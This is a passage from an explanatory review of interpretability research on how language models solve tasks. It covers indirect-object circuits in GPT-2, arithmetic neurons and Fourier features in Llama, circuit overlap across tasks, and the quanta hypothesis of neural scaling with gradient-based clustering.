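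The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. The overlap was small, but about twice the 46 or so connections that two random sets of the same sizes would share. Across 20 searches, 11 connections appeared every time, which would almost never happen by chance. A core of 11 connections alone produced the right name more than 90 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues reduced the core to three connections, running from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, and these still produced the right name 86.7 per cent of the time.

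That head, number 7 in layer 10, is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers. With its other inputs at zero, the head probably cannot attend selectively, so it suppresses each name roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head suppresses "John" more and the circuit favors "Mary". In the intact model, the same head attends to "Mary", the right answer, and suppresses it. The three-connection circuit can therefore solve the task when extracted from GPT-2, but it may not be the solution GPT-2 uses.

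Chen and colleagues also excluded the three connections from the search. The search then failed on the mixed task but succeeded on each name order separately. They infer that none of the three connections is essential. But with the order fixed, the right answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit could find it without detecting any repetition.

The overlap between circuits also depends on the criterion used to find them. With another search method, Edge Pruning, any two circuits shared at least 34 per cent of their connections when they had to match the model's probabilities for all words. When they only had to score the right name above the other one, the lowest overlap was 6 per cent. Much of the variety therefore comes from using the two-name score, which is a looser test.

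That is probably not the only source. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes work by Méloux and colleagues on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits still reproduced the same behaviour. Different connections can also carry the same computation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

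### A template that draws on general parts

Several of the heads do the same work on text that has no indirect objects. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 short sequences of random tokens, each repeated once. The two previous-token heads attended to the preceding token more than any other heads in the model did, and two of the induction heads and two of the duplicate-token heads were also among the strongest of their kind. The task itself also doesn't require so many parts. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer with two heads that solved a symbolic version perfectly after training on nothing else. GPT-2, which learned to predict all kinds of text, seems to handle these sentences with heads it also uses elsewhere. "Indirect object identification" is therefore better understood as the name of a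 template that GPT-2 completes using general parts than as a unit in the model.

Researchers chose the templates, the score and the comparison sentences, and decided to look for attention heads. They also set the cut-off for membership, such as a 2 per cent effect for the backup heads. Given those choices, the heads do well on recurrence and intervention. They do fairly well on rediscovery, since Franco and colleagues recovered much of the same circuit without comparison sentences, though the exact sets of connections vary between searches. The description predicted that a second "Mary" would cause errors, but it does not predict which ordinary sentences GPT-2 gets wrong. On compression, the list of 26 heads is short, but it leaves the MLPs unexplained, and nobody in these studies measured whether it shortens a description of the whole model. Coverage is the weakest point, because the 15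 templates represent a tiny part of ordinary text and the study was not designed to measure how much of the rest these heads explain.

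## Arithmetic and grammar, where task boundaries and mechanisms part

A task can fail to match a mechanism in two ways. A model may use many separate processes for one task, or one process for many tasks. Top-down studies of arithmetic have found apparent examples of both in two versions of the same model.

### One task, many mechanisms

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that language models do arithmetic neither by memorising answers nor by following a procedure like the column-by-column addition children learn. They studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with the four basic operators. Llama 3 treats each number below 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce the whole answer at once rather than digit by digit.

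Using activation patching, the team found a circuit that was 96 per cent faithful on average. In the example, one attention head copies "226" to the position of the equals sign, another copies the minus sign and a third copies "68". From layer 16 onwards, the MLPs at that position turn this information into an answer. In each of these layers, the circuit needs only about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent of the total.

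To see what these neurons do, Nikankin and colleagues plotted each one's activation for every pair of numbers. Many neurons follow a simple rule. One in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, to a pattern of digits, or to two equal numbers. No single rule picks out 158, but several together can. Four rules of the kinds the team catalogued would be enough:

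- The result lies between 150 and 180, which leaves 31 candidates.
- Its tens digit is 5, which leaves 150 to 159.
- It leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, which leaves 153 and 158.
- It is even, which leaves 158.

Each neuron adds a little to the logits of the numbers that fit its rule, and 158 gets the highest logit because it fits every rule. The model doesn't eliminate candidates one after another.

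The team matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one rule, then tested the rules by ablation. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy on other sums fell less. Accuracy on the rule's own sums probably didn't fall further because neurons for other rules still contributed to the right answer. Accuracy fell much more when the team removed neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum than when they removed the same number from rules that didn't apply.

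The rules are less useful for predicting mistakes. The sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the sums it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had suspected that the model fails when too few rules apply. On the sums it got wrong, the neurons supported the right answer slightly less.

### Many tasks, one mechanism

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked a slightly newer version, Llama 3.1 8B, questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model answered every question correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55 per cent of them when it fell in a later one. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months in a circle, with December next to January. If the model answered by moving the required number of places around this circle, passing December should be no harder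 than any other step.

To find out what the model does instead, the team used distributed alignment search, which looks for the part of an activation vector that carries a particular piece of information. Take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October". If some part of the vector holds the starting month, copying only that part from the October prompt into the April prompt should make the model answer "December", which is two months after October. The researchers specify the expected answers, and an algorithm learns which directions in the vector to swap so that the model gives them. The model's own weights stay fixed. If $h_o$ is the vector from the original prompt and $h_c$ the one from the other prompt, the swap produces

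$$h = h_o + R(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o),$$

where the columns of $R$ are the learned directions. Everything in $h_o$ outside those directions stays the same. For the months, eight directions out of 4,096 were enough.

Just before the MLP in layer 18, the team could swap the starting point and the number of steps separately, with success rates of 93 to 99 per cent for months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and the team could now swap the answer. This suggests the MLP combines the two inputs.

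The team then swapped activations between calendar questions and plain sums. Copying the answer directions from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model say "February", which is month 14 if the count continues past December. Copying from "six months after August" into a sum tended to produce 14, since August is the eighth month. In more than 60 per cent of swaps of this second kind, the model gave the predicted sum or, for unclear reasons, that sum plus 100. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but the swaps produced different numbers for them, so the model had not yet converted the sum into a month. When the model answered a question about months wrongly, the swap still produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time, so many of its mistakes seem to come from the conversion.

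### Numbers as positions on dials

In layer 18 the model represents these sums with Fourier features, which work like the hands of several dials. On a dial with period $T$, $n$ sits at an angle of $360° \times n/T$. With period 10, the number 14 sits at 144°, the same place as 4 and 24. With period 20, 14 sits at 252° and 4 at 72°, so the two numbers have different positions. With period 2, the position depends only on whether the number is even or odd. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit counting in tens, whereas a dial for months would have a period of 12. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) had already reported a circular representation for each digit in two models.

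The team located the dials using plain addition, then adjusted them during calendar questions. "Four months after March" gives a sum of 7, so setting the dials to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over many prompts, the answers did move to the chosen month. But the team had to amplify the signal to ten times its normal strength, and the change largely failed on some individual prompts.

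Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18, do most of the addition in that layer. The team selected neurons whose output overlapped with the answer directions for plain addition by more than a set amount. These neurons fall into groups by period, and the outputs within each group add up to a vector that points to the sum's position in that period's cycle. Two of the neurons represent whether the sum is odd or even, and removing only these two shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent, with calendar questions limited to one full cycle.

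| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons removed | All other neurons in that MLP removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 |
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 |

Weekdays fit the account least well. Swaps between weekdays and sums line up only if Monday counts as 5, but turning the dials worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues don't claim to know how the model numbers the days. They also didn't study how it converts a sum back into a month or a day. The four tasks therefore share the addition step, but the conversion may well differ between them.

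### Whether the two accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues describe a loose collection of rules, while the other team describes a general mechanism for addition. Much of this disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron with period 5 responds to every fifth number, and Nikankin and colleagues would list it under a rule about remainders. The neuron does follow one narrow rule on its own, but the period-5 neurons together give the sum's remainder after division by 5 for a wide range of inputs, which is closer to an algorithm.

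The teams also looked at different parts of the model. Feucht and colleagues studied one layer, while the rules came from the whole second half of the network, and several of the published examples that favour particular answers are in the last few layers. Perhaps layer 18 computes the Fourier features and later layers use rules about ranges and digits to turn them into a token. That would fit Nikankin and colleagues' view that Fourier features are real but only part of the process. Neither team tested this combination.

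*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) divides the same computation in a third way. It groups neurons by the digit position they help produce and tests the groups by swapping their activations. A period-10 dial determines the units digit, so some "units" neurons could be period-10 neurons under another name. The number of mechanisms in addition therefore depends partly on how finely researchers describe it, as we would expect from Craver's argument. The finding that calendar questions and plain addition share a step depends less on the description, because activations from one task produce predictable answers in the other.

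### Shared heads in two word tasks

Reuse also occurs in tasks without numbers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, first found that GPT-2 Medium has much the same circuit for indirect objects as GPT-2 small. They then gave it one solved example, followed by a description such as "there is a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and asked for the colour of the pencil. The two tasks have little in common grammatically, but in both the model has to copy the right item from a few candidates earlier in the text.

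The circuits shared 25 (78 per cent) of the 32 heads that were important for either task. In both, some heads detect a repeated word, here "pencil", and mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in what guides the mover heads. In the indirect-object task, inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, while in the colour task three other heads steer them towards the right object.

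GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours on the table, but it chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were active but did not favour the right colour. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, as expected from their role in the indirect-object circuit. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes.

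This is not a usable repair, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. A negative mover head suppresses what it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers was almost bound to help, and this change alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent. Changing only the inhibition heads gives better evidence, because the circuit found on the indirect-object task correctly predicted how they would interact with the mover heads. Accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as they do with indirect objects.

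### Broad categories such as grammar

Human categories might still fit larger parts of a model, even if individual heads and neurons serve several tasks. Some neuroscientists hold that the brain handles language in a network separate from the regions for reasoning and world knowledge. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) looked for a similar division in five models with two to eight billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

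They compared five formal tasks, which concern the form of language, with five functional tasks, which concern its use. The formal tasks included subject–verb agreement and making plurals of invented words. The functional tasks included indirect objects, coloured objects and naming a country's capital. For each task they found the smallest circuit, ranked by estimated importance, that kept at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. They measured the overlap between circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ as intersection over union,

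$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|},$$

which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.

Formal circuits overlapped only slightly more with one another (median 0.15) than with functional circuits (median 0.11). If grammar had its own region in these models, formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with functional ones. Nearly all the overlaps exceeded what random circuits would share. Much of the shared part consisted of connections between MLPs, and every circuit included every MLP layer. Arithmetic, which the team tested only in Llama 3 8B, didn't overlap especially with comparing years, though both tasks involve numbers.

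Hanna and colleagues also measured cross-task faithfulness, how much of a task's performance another task's circuit can recover. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when the circuit and the task came from different categories. Grouping the tasks by these scores separated all the formal tasks from the functional ones, and the separation became clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons. So the formal category corresponds to something in the models, but only weakly. A typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task, which is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism for grammar.

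### What an overlap figure counts

Overlap figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies count the same kind of part. The table gives intersection over union for several comparisons. The values for the operators' attention heads and for months are calculated from the part counts reported in the studies.

| Tasks compared | Parts counted | Overlap | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arithmetic operators (average) | MLP layers | 1.00 | Nikankin and colleagues |
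| Two arithmetic operators (average) | Attention heads | 0.34 | Nikankin and colleagues |
| Two arithmetic operators (average) | Important neurons | 0.54 | Nikankin and colleagues |
| Months and addition | Important neurons in layer 18 | 0.57 | Feucht and colleagues |
| Indirect objects and coloured objects | Attention heads | 0.78 | Merullo and colleagues |
| Indirect objects, coloured objects and entity tracking (average) | Connections | 0.27 | Hanna and colleagues |

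A large component can serve two tasks in different ways. Two arithmetic operators that use the same MLP layer may rely on different neurons within it, so they look identical when compared by layer. Two tasks can also use the same pair of heads but route information to them along different connections. This may partly explain why the indirect-object and coloured-objects tasks overlap so much more by heads than by connections, although the models and the rules for including a component also differed.

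Overlap also depends on circuit size. Subtraction needs six attention heads and multiplication needs the same six plus 14 others, so their overlap is only 6/20, or 0.30. Among the connection-based circuits, the subject–verb agreement circuit used 0.71 per cent of a model's connections on average and the coloured-objects circuit used 3.00 per cent. At those sizes, their overlap could not exceed about 0.24.

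Researchers have interpreted similar overlap figures in opposite ways. Nikankin and colleagues treat an overlap of 0.54 between operators as low enough to justify a separate circuit for each, though it means that two operators share about 70 per cent of their important neurons. Feucht and colleagues find that all 16 of the neurons for months are among the 28 for addition, an overlap of 0.57, and call this a shared mechanism. The swaps between tasks are better evidence for a shared mechanism than the overlap is.

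### Human choices and the six tests

Researchers chose all these tasks, and their methods also influenced which parts they found. Nikankin and colleagues wrote the list of rules themselves and name this as a limitation. Feucht and colleagues decided which pieces of information to search for and set the cut-off for the 28 neurons by eye. Merullo and colleagues compared the top 2 per cent of heads, and Hanna and colleagues relied on their 85 per cent threshold.

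Of the units in these studies, the addition neurons fare best. They recur across four tasks, and removing them harms performance as expected, including on reworded questions. The account also predicted the results of swaps between tasks, except for the odd numbering of weekdays. A search that began with no chosen task has also found addition neurons, but Feucht and colleagues examined only one model. The arithmetic rules appear in four models and predict which neurons matter for a sum, but they poorly predict which sums the model gets wrong. Six dials and 28 neurons make a much shorter description than thousands of neurons with a rule for each, though neither team measured whether its units compress the model. Coverage is low because sums and dates make up little of ordinary text. The MLP connections common to all of Hanna and colleagues' circuits probably cover much more, but nobody has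 yet described them in a testable way.

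## The quanta hypothesis and the clustering of gradients

Researchers supplied the task in the studies that found circuits for indirect objects, arithmetic and grammar. Researchers working bottom-up need another reason to expect separate units in a model, and one came from research on why larger models perform better. As developers add training data or parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, mostly weights), a model's average loss falls smoothly and predictably. But when researchers test particular abilities, some seem to appear suddenly at a certain size.

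Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed one explanation for both observations. A model learns a very large number of separate skills, each in a single jump, and the average loss looks smooth because it combines many small jumps. If this is right, the skills are obvious units for explaining a model, and researchers could list them without first choosing tasks.

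### Three claims about what models learn

Michaud and colleagues call these skills quanta, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts. A quantum is an indivisible module that might, for example, retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm. To continue "2534 + 7261 =", a model needs some way of adding, because memorising every possible sum would be very inefficient. The hypothesis has three parts:

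1. Many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta. A model either has or hasn't learned each one, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so well-trained models learn them in order of usefulness. A larger model gets further down the same list.
3. The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

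The first claim could be true without the others. For example, models might learn discrete skills in an order that varies between training runs. The second claim is important for interpretability because it implies that a large model contains the units of a smaller one plus some more. Researchers could then study small models and expect much of what they find to carry over to larger ones.

### From frequencies to a scaling law

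Let $p_k$ be the probability that a randomly chosen prediction uses the quantum at rank $k$, where rank 1 is the most frequently used. The third claim is that

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all ranks, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Michaud and colleagues assume that every prediction uses one quantum, and that its average loss is $b$ before the model learns that quantum and $a$ afterwards. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

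$$L_n = \sum_{k \le n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k>n} b\,p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k.$$

Even a model that had learned every quantum would have a loss of $a$. The excess above $a$ is proportional to the total frequency of the quanta that the model hasn't learned, and an integral gives a good approximation of that total:

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

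The excess loss is therefore proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count $N$, so the excess loss is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$.

Scaling with data is different because rare quanta appear in few training examples. Suppose a model needs to see $\tau$ examples of a quantum to learn it. With $D$ training examples, the last quantum it learns satisfies $D\,p_n = \tau$. This makes $n$ proportional to $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ and the excess loss proportional to $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. The excess loss scales with the number of training steps by the same exponent if the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

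If $\alpha = 0.4$, predictions use the first quantum 32 per cent of the time, the tenth 1.3 per cent and the hundredth 0.05 per cent. A model with ten times as many parameters learns ten times as many quanta, which reduces the excess loss to $10^{-0.4}$, or 40 per cent, of its previous value. The exponent for data is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. If learning a quantum takes 50 examples that use it, the model can learn about the first 100 quanta from 100,000 examples and about 525 from a million. With ten times the data, it learns only about five times as many quanta, and the excess loss falls to 52 per cent of its previous value.

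The derivation also assumes that learning any quantum improves the predictions that use it by the same amount. Michaud and colleagues show that some other assumptions still give a power law or something close to one. A more serious simplification is that the derivation treats parameters and data as separate limits on the number of quanta. In practice, developers can partly make up for a smaller model with more data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes a formula in which parameters and data jointly determine how many skills a model learns, but presents it as a smooth interpolation between the two limits. The derivation also does not explain why the frequencies should follow a power law.

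### A toy task with known quanta

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew the quanta. Each input had 500 control bits, exactly one of which was on, followed by 100 random task bits. The control bit that was on selected one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to compute the parity of three specific task bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. If a subtask used bits 2, 7 and 31, the network had to learn from examples that the other 97 task bits were irrelevant. The $k$th most common subtask appeared with frequency proportional to $k^{-1.4}$, so $\alpha$ was 0.4.

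The team trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped. These drops came at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly. Networks with more neurons or more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency.

The exponents matched less well. The predicted exponent for the fall in loss with training steps was 0.29, but the measured one was 0.45. Part of the gap arises because rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected. A subtask that was ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, instead of ten. Including this in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The limited number of subtasks probably also contributes, because the derivation assumes an endless list, while the loss here reaches zero after the 500th.

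When Michaud and colleagues varied $\alpha$, the exponent for parameters was below the prediction at small values of $\alpha$ and above it at large ones. The exponent for data was well above the prediction at small values. They suspect this happened because they stopped training when the average loss was lowest, before the network had learned some of the subtasks. When they counted every subtask the network eventually learned, the number grew with data about as predicted.

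Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, suggest why rare skills might take less time to learn than their frequency implies. Adam, the training algorithm in these experiments, rescales the update to each weight, so a weak gradient doesn't necessarily mean small steps. A common skill dominates the updates until the network has learned it, and then a rarer one can progress quickly. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect. In an extreme version, every skill takes equally long to learn, and the exponent for steps rises from $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ to $\alpha$. When they trained networks on the parity task, the best settings of Adam tended to give exponents between these two values. The exponent therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as on the skills in the data.

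Evidence from language models is mixed. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of model size and data found exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given that parameter exponent, the quanta derivation would predict 0.25 for data. But Liu and colleagues cite a reanalysis that puts the data exponent at 0.37, above the parameter exponent, whereas the derivation requires it to be lower. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies and found them too messy to support or contradict their model.

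### Monogenic and polygenic predictions

Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of the Pythia language models on about 10 million individual tokens. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that convert tokens to vectors. The average loss of the six smaller models fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.083. The team excluded the largest model from this estimate because it did not fit the trend.

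If every prediction depended on one quantum, the loss on each token would drop once, at the model size where that quantum is first learned. Some tokens behaved this way, but most improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. If the quanta hypothesis is true, most predictions are polygenic, although the derivation of the scaling law assumes that each depends on one quantum.

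The losses were also distributed differently from those in the toy task, where a network had either solved a subtask or not. In the Pythia models, losses near zero were by far the most common, but the rest did not form a second group of unsolved tokens. Most of the average loss came from tokens with much higher losses.

### Grouping predictions by their gradients

The hypothesis doesn't say what the quanta of a language model are. To look for them, Michaud and colleagues developed an algorithm called quanta discovery from gradients, which computes a separate gradient for each prediction and compares them. If a model uses the same module for two predictions, the gradients for the weights in that module may be similar. If it uses different modules, the gradients may hardly overlap. The algorithm has four steps:

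1. For each prediction $i$, compute the gradient $g_i$ of its loss with respect to the model's weights.
2. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Call the result $\hat g_i$.
3. Measure the similarity of each pair by the angle between them: $s_{ij} = 1 - \arccos(\hat g_i \cdot \hat g_j)/\pi$. Identical directions score 1, directions at right angles 0.5 and opposite directions 0.
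4. Apply spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network. It divides the predictions into a chosen number of groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups.

Imagine a model with only three weights, of which the first two count upwards and the third handles page layout. Predictions A and B continue sequences of numbers and have gradients (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0). Prediction C is a line break, with gradient (0, 0, 2). Prediction D is the next number in a numbered list, which requires both counting and layout, and its gradient is (4, 4, 7). Dividing by the lengths gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.44, 0.44, 0.78). The similarities are:

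| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.91 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 1 |

With two clusters, the algorithm puts A and B in one and C and D in the other. D uses both the counting and layout modules but can belong to only one cluster, so the clustering doesn't show its link to counting. If D's gradient had been (2, 2, 1), D would have joined A and B, and the clustering wouldn't have shown its link to layout. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that treating every prediction as monogenic is probably unrealistic.

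### Clusters in the smallest Pythia model

Comparing gradients takes a lot of compute, so the team used only the smallest Pythia model. They chose 10,000 tokens from its test data to which the model had given a probability above about 90 per cent. They did this because predictions can be grouped by mechanism only if the model has a mechanism for them, and because very low losses are more likely to be monogenic.

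They also left out tokens that the model could predict by copying from a repeated sequence. Such tokens are common, and in early experiments the algorithm had trouble grouping them together. This failure is worrying because the induction heads that continue repeated sequences are among the best-documented parts of language models, and a method for finding a model's own units should be able to find them.

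Michaud and colleagues divided the remaining tokens into 400 clusters, with an average of 25 tokens each. They report that many, but not all, show a coherent behaviour. In one of the clearest, each token continues a numerical sequence, though the numbers themselves differ. Another contains line breaks, and researchers have since investigated how models predict them. Michaud and colleagues don't say how many clusters were incoherent or describe any of them.

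Most clusters group predictions of the same token, which could partly be a result of the method. The team left out the gradients of the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back, partly because they may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. But the gradients in the other layers also depend on which token was correct, so two predictions of the same token may look similar even if the model reached them differently. After reading the clusters, the team concluded that the predictions in each one usually had a common reason too.

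They also tried the algorithm on a model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster contained the word "time" after "Once upon a". Others contained commas after time phrases such as "a few moments later", quotation marks that open a line of speech, and nouns that the story had already mentioned. The method therefore finds behaviour that a top-down study would be unlikely to start from, such as placing a comma after a time phrase.

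### Cluster sizes and the predicted power law

The clusters also offered a way to test the third part of the hypothesis. If the Pythia models improve with size as a power law with exponent 0.083, the frequency of the $k$th most common quantum should be proportional to $k^{-1.083}$. Cluster size plotted against rank on logarithmic axes should then follow a line with a slope of about −1.08.

The slope depends on the number of clusters, and nobody knows the right number. Michaud and colleagues ran the clustering with many cluster counts, plotted all the curves together and measured the slope of their shared outer edge, which was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They estimate the uncertainty as at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the prediction.

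They also ran the algorithm on the parity task, where it returned a slope of about −1.1, shallower than the true slope of −1.4. The measured slope for Pythia was already steeper than predicted, so if the same bias affected it, the real slope would be even further from the prediction.

The test is also too imprecise to distinguish the hypothesis from many alternatives. A slope of −1.24 with an uncertainty of 0.2 is consistent with any scaling exponent between 0.04 and 0.44, which includes the 0.34 of the Chinchilla models as well as Pythia's 0.083. The expected slope also assumes that the scaling exponent equals $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues simulated models that had to fit many skills into too few dimensions, so the skills interfered with one another. When skill frequencies were proportional to $1/k$, the loss fell with model size with an exponent of about 0.34, while the quanta derivation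 gives zero. Even an exact measurement of the cluster sizes would therefore not settle whether quanta explain the scaling law.

### The dispute over discreteness

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. One reason to doubt this is that apparent jumps in ability can come from how researchers score a model, as Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises gradually from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of a correct answer jumps from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent.

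This doesn't explain the sharp drops on individual Pythia tokens, because the team measured the loss, which changes gradually if the model's probabilities do. But the drops could be noise. The team had only one training run at each size, and another run might have done well or badly on a given token by chance. Michaud and colleagues suggest training several models of each size from different random seeds and checking whether their average loss on a token falls smoothly. An average could hide real jumps, however, if different runs learn the same quantum at slightly different sizes. It would be more informative to check whether the individual runs fall into a high-loss group and a low-loss group, with few in between.

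Smooth improvement is harder to use as evidence in either direction. A defender of the hypothesis can say that a token whose loss falls gradually is polygenic, with each small improvement coming from another quantum. Michaud and colleagues concede that it may be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process than to assume that most predictions depend on many hidden jumps. Jumps do add up to a smooth curve in the parity task, but this doesn't show that they do so in language models.

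In his January 2026 essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud leans towards a weak version of the hypothesis and says he knows of no clean experiment that could falsify it. Without such an experiment, the hypothesis is a reason to look for discrete units, but evidence that they exist has to come from finding them.

### Skills that build on other skills

In the original model, quanta are independent, and networks learn the most frequently used ones first. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) changed the parity task to see what happens when one skill depends on others. Four simple subtasks each required computing the parity of four bits, and a composite subtask required computing the parity of all 16. None of 40 networks trained only on the composite subtask learned it within two billion examples. When training also included the simple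 subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite one, usually within 200 million examples.

Frequency alone would predict the opposite, because the composite subtask made up all the training examples in the first case and a fifth of them in the second. Presumably the networks first learned the four simple parities and then combined them, which is much easier than finding 16 relevant bits at once. Michaud and colleagues caution that the task is contrived and that the effect may be weaker in real data.

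Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build this dependence into the theory. They estimate that the time to learn a quantum $q$, for a model that already has the set of quanta $I$, is

$$T_q(I) \propto \frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q}.$$

Here $p_q$ is the share of examples that require quantum $q$, and $\kappa_q(I)$ is how hard $q$ is to learn given the quanta already in $I$. For example, computing $x^8$ may be hard for a network to learn directly but easy once it can square a number, since squaring three times gives the answer.

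They tested the theory on tasks that combined two parities with the NAND operation, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. Each task had one parity of its own and one shared by all the tasks. A network that has learned only the task's own parity can determine the answer when that parity is 0, but when it is 1 the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average loss should be half a bit. As predicted, the loss on one task they tracked paused near half a bit, then dropped again when the network learned the shared parity. This is a clear example of a polygenic prediction, but they could recognise it only because they had built the task from two known parts.

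The same function can also correspond to different quanta, depending on the training data. When composite tasks were only slightly more common than the simpler tasks they could build on, networks learned the simpler ones first. When the composite tasks were five times as common, networks learned most of them before the simpler ones, apparently without building on those. A complete description of a task therefore doesn't determine whether a model will handle it as one unit or several.

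Minniti and colleagues also suggest where the power law might come from. A few general skills, such as identifying a noun phrase, are useful in many contexts and combine into a much larger number of specialised ones, such as finding a particular kind of bug in a program. If frequency falls at the right rate as the number of skills grows, the result is a power law, but that rate is again an assumption.

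Treating skills as independent may still be a good approximation when some skills are much more common than others. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) finds that a model with fully independent skills predicts how a small network learns the original parity task. It suggests that this is because the network learns the skills in stages, so they hardly interact.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked nine full-sized language models on 91 tasks during training. Of these tasks, 38 combined simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. The models reached a fixed level of accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and they learned most composite tasks after their parts. This supports the idea of a common learning order, but the similarity disappeared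 when the researchers defined learning a task as reaching a set fraction of each model's own best score. The researchers also wrote the tasks themselves and don't claim that the tasks are the model's smallest units.

A skill that a network learns in one step need not have its own neurons. In another experiment, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity subtasks. They then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one family's composite subtask recoverable with a little more training. They could often still recover some performance on the other family's composite subtask. The overlap between the two varied across training runs. Researchers with a correct list of quanta might therefore still not know where each one is in the model.

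### Human choices in the clusters

The clustering doesn't require anyone to name a task, but it still depends on many human choices. Michaud and colleagues chose to compare gradients, and they chose which layers to ignore, which tokens to include and how many clusters to form. They then read the clusters and judged which ones made sense.

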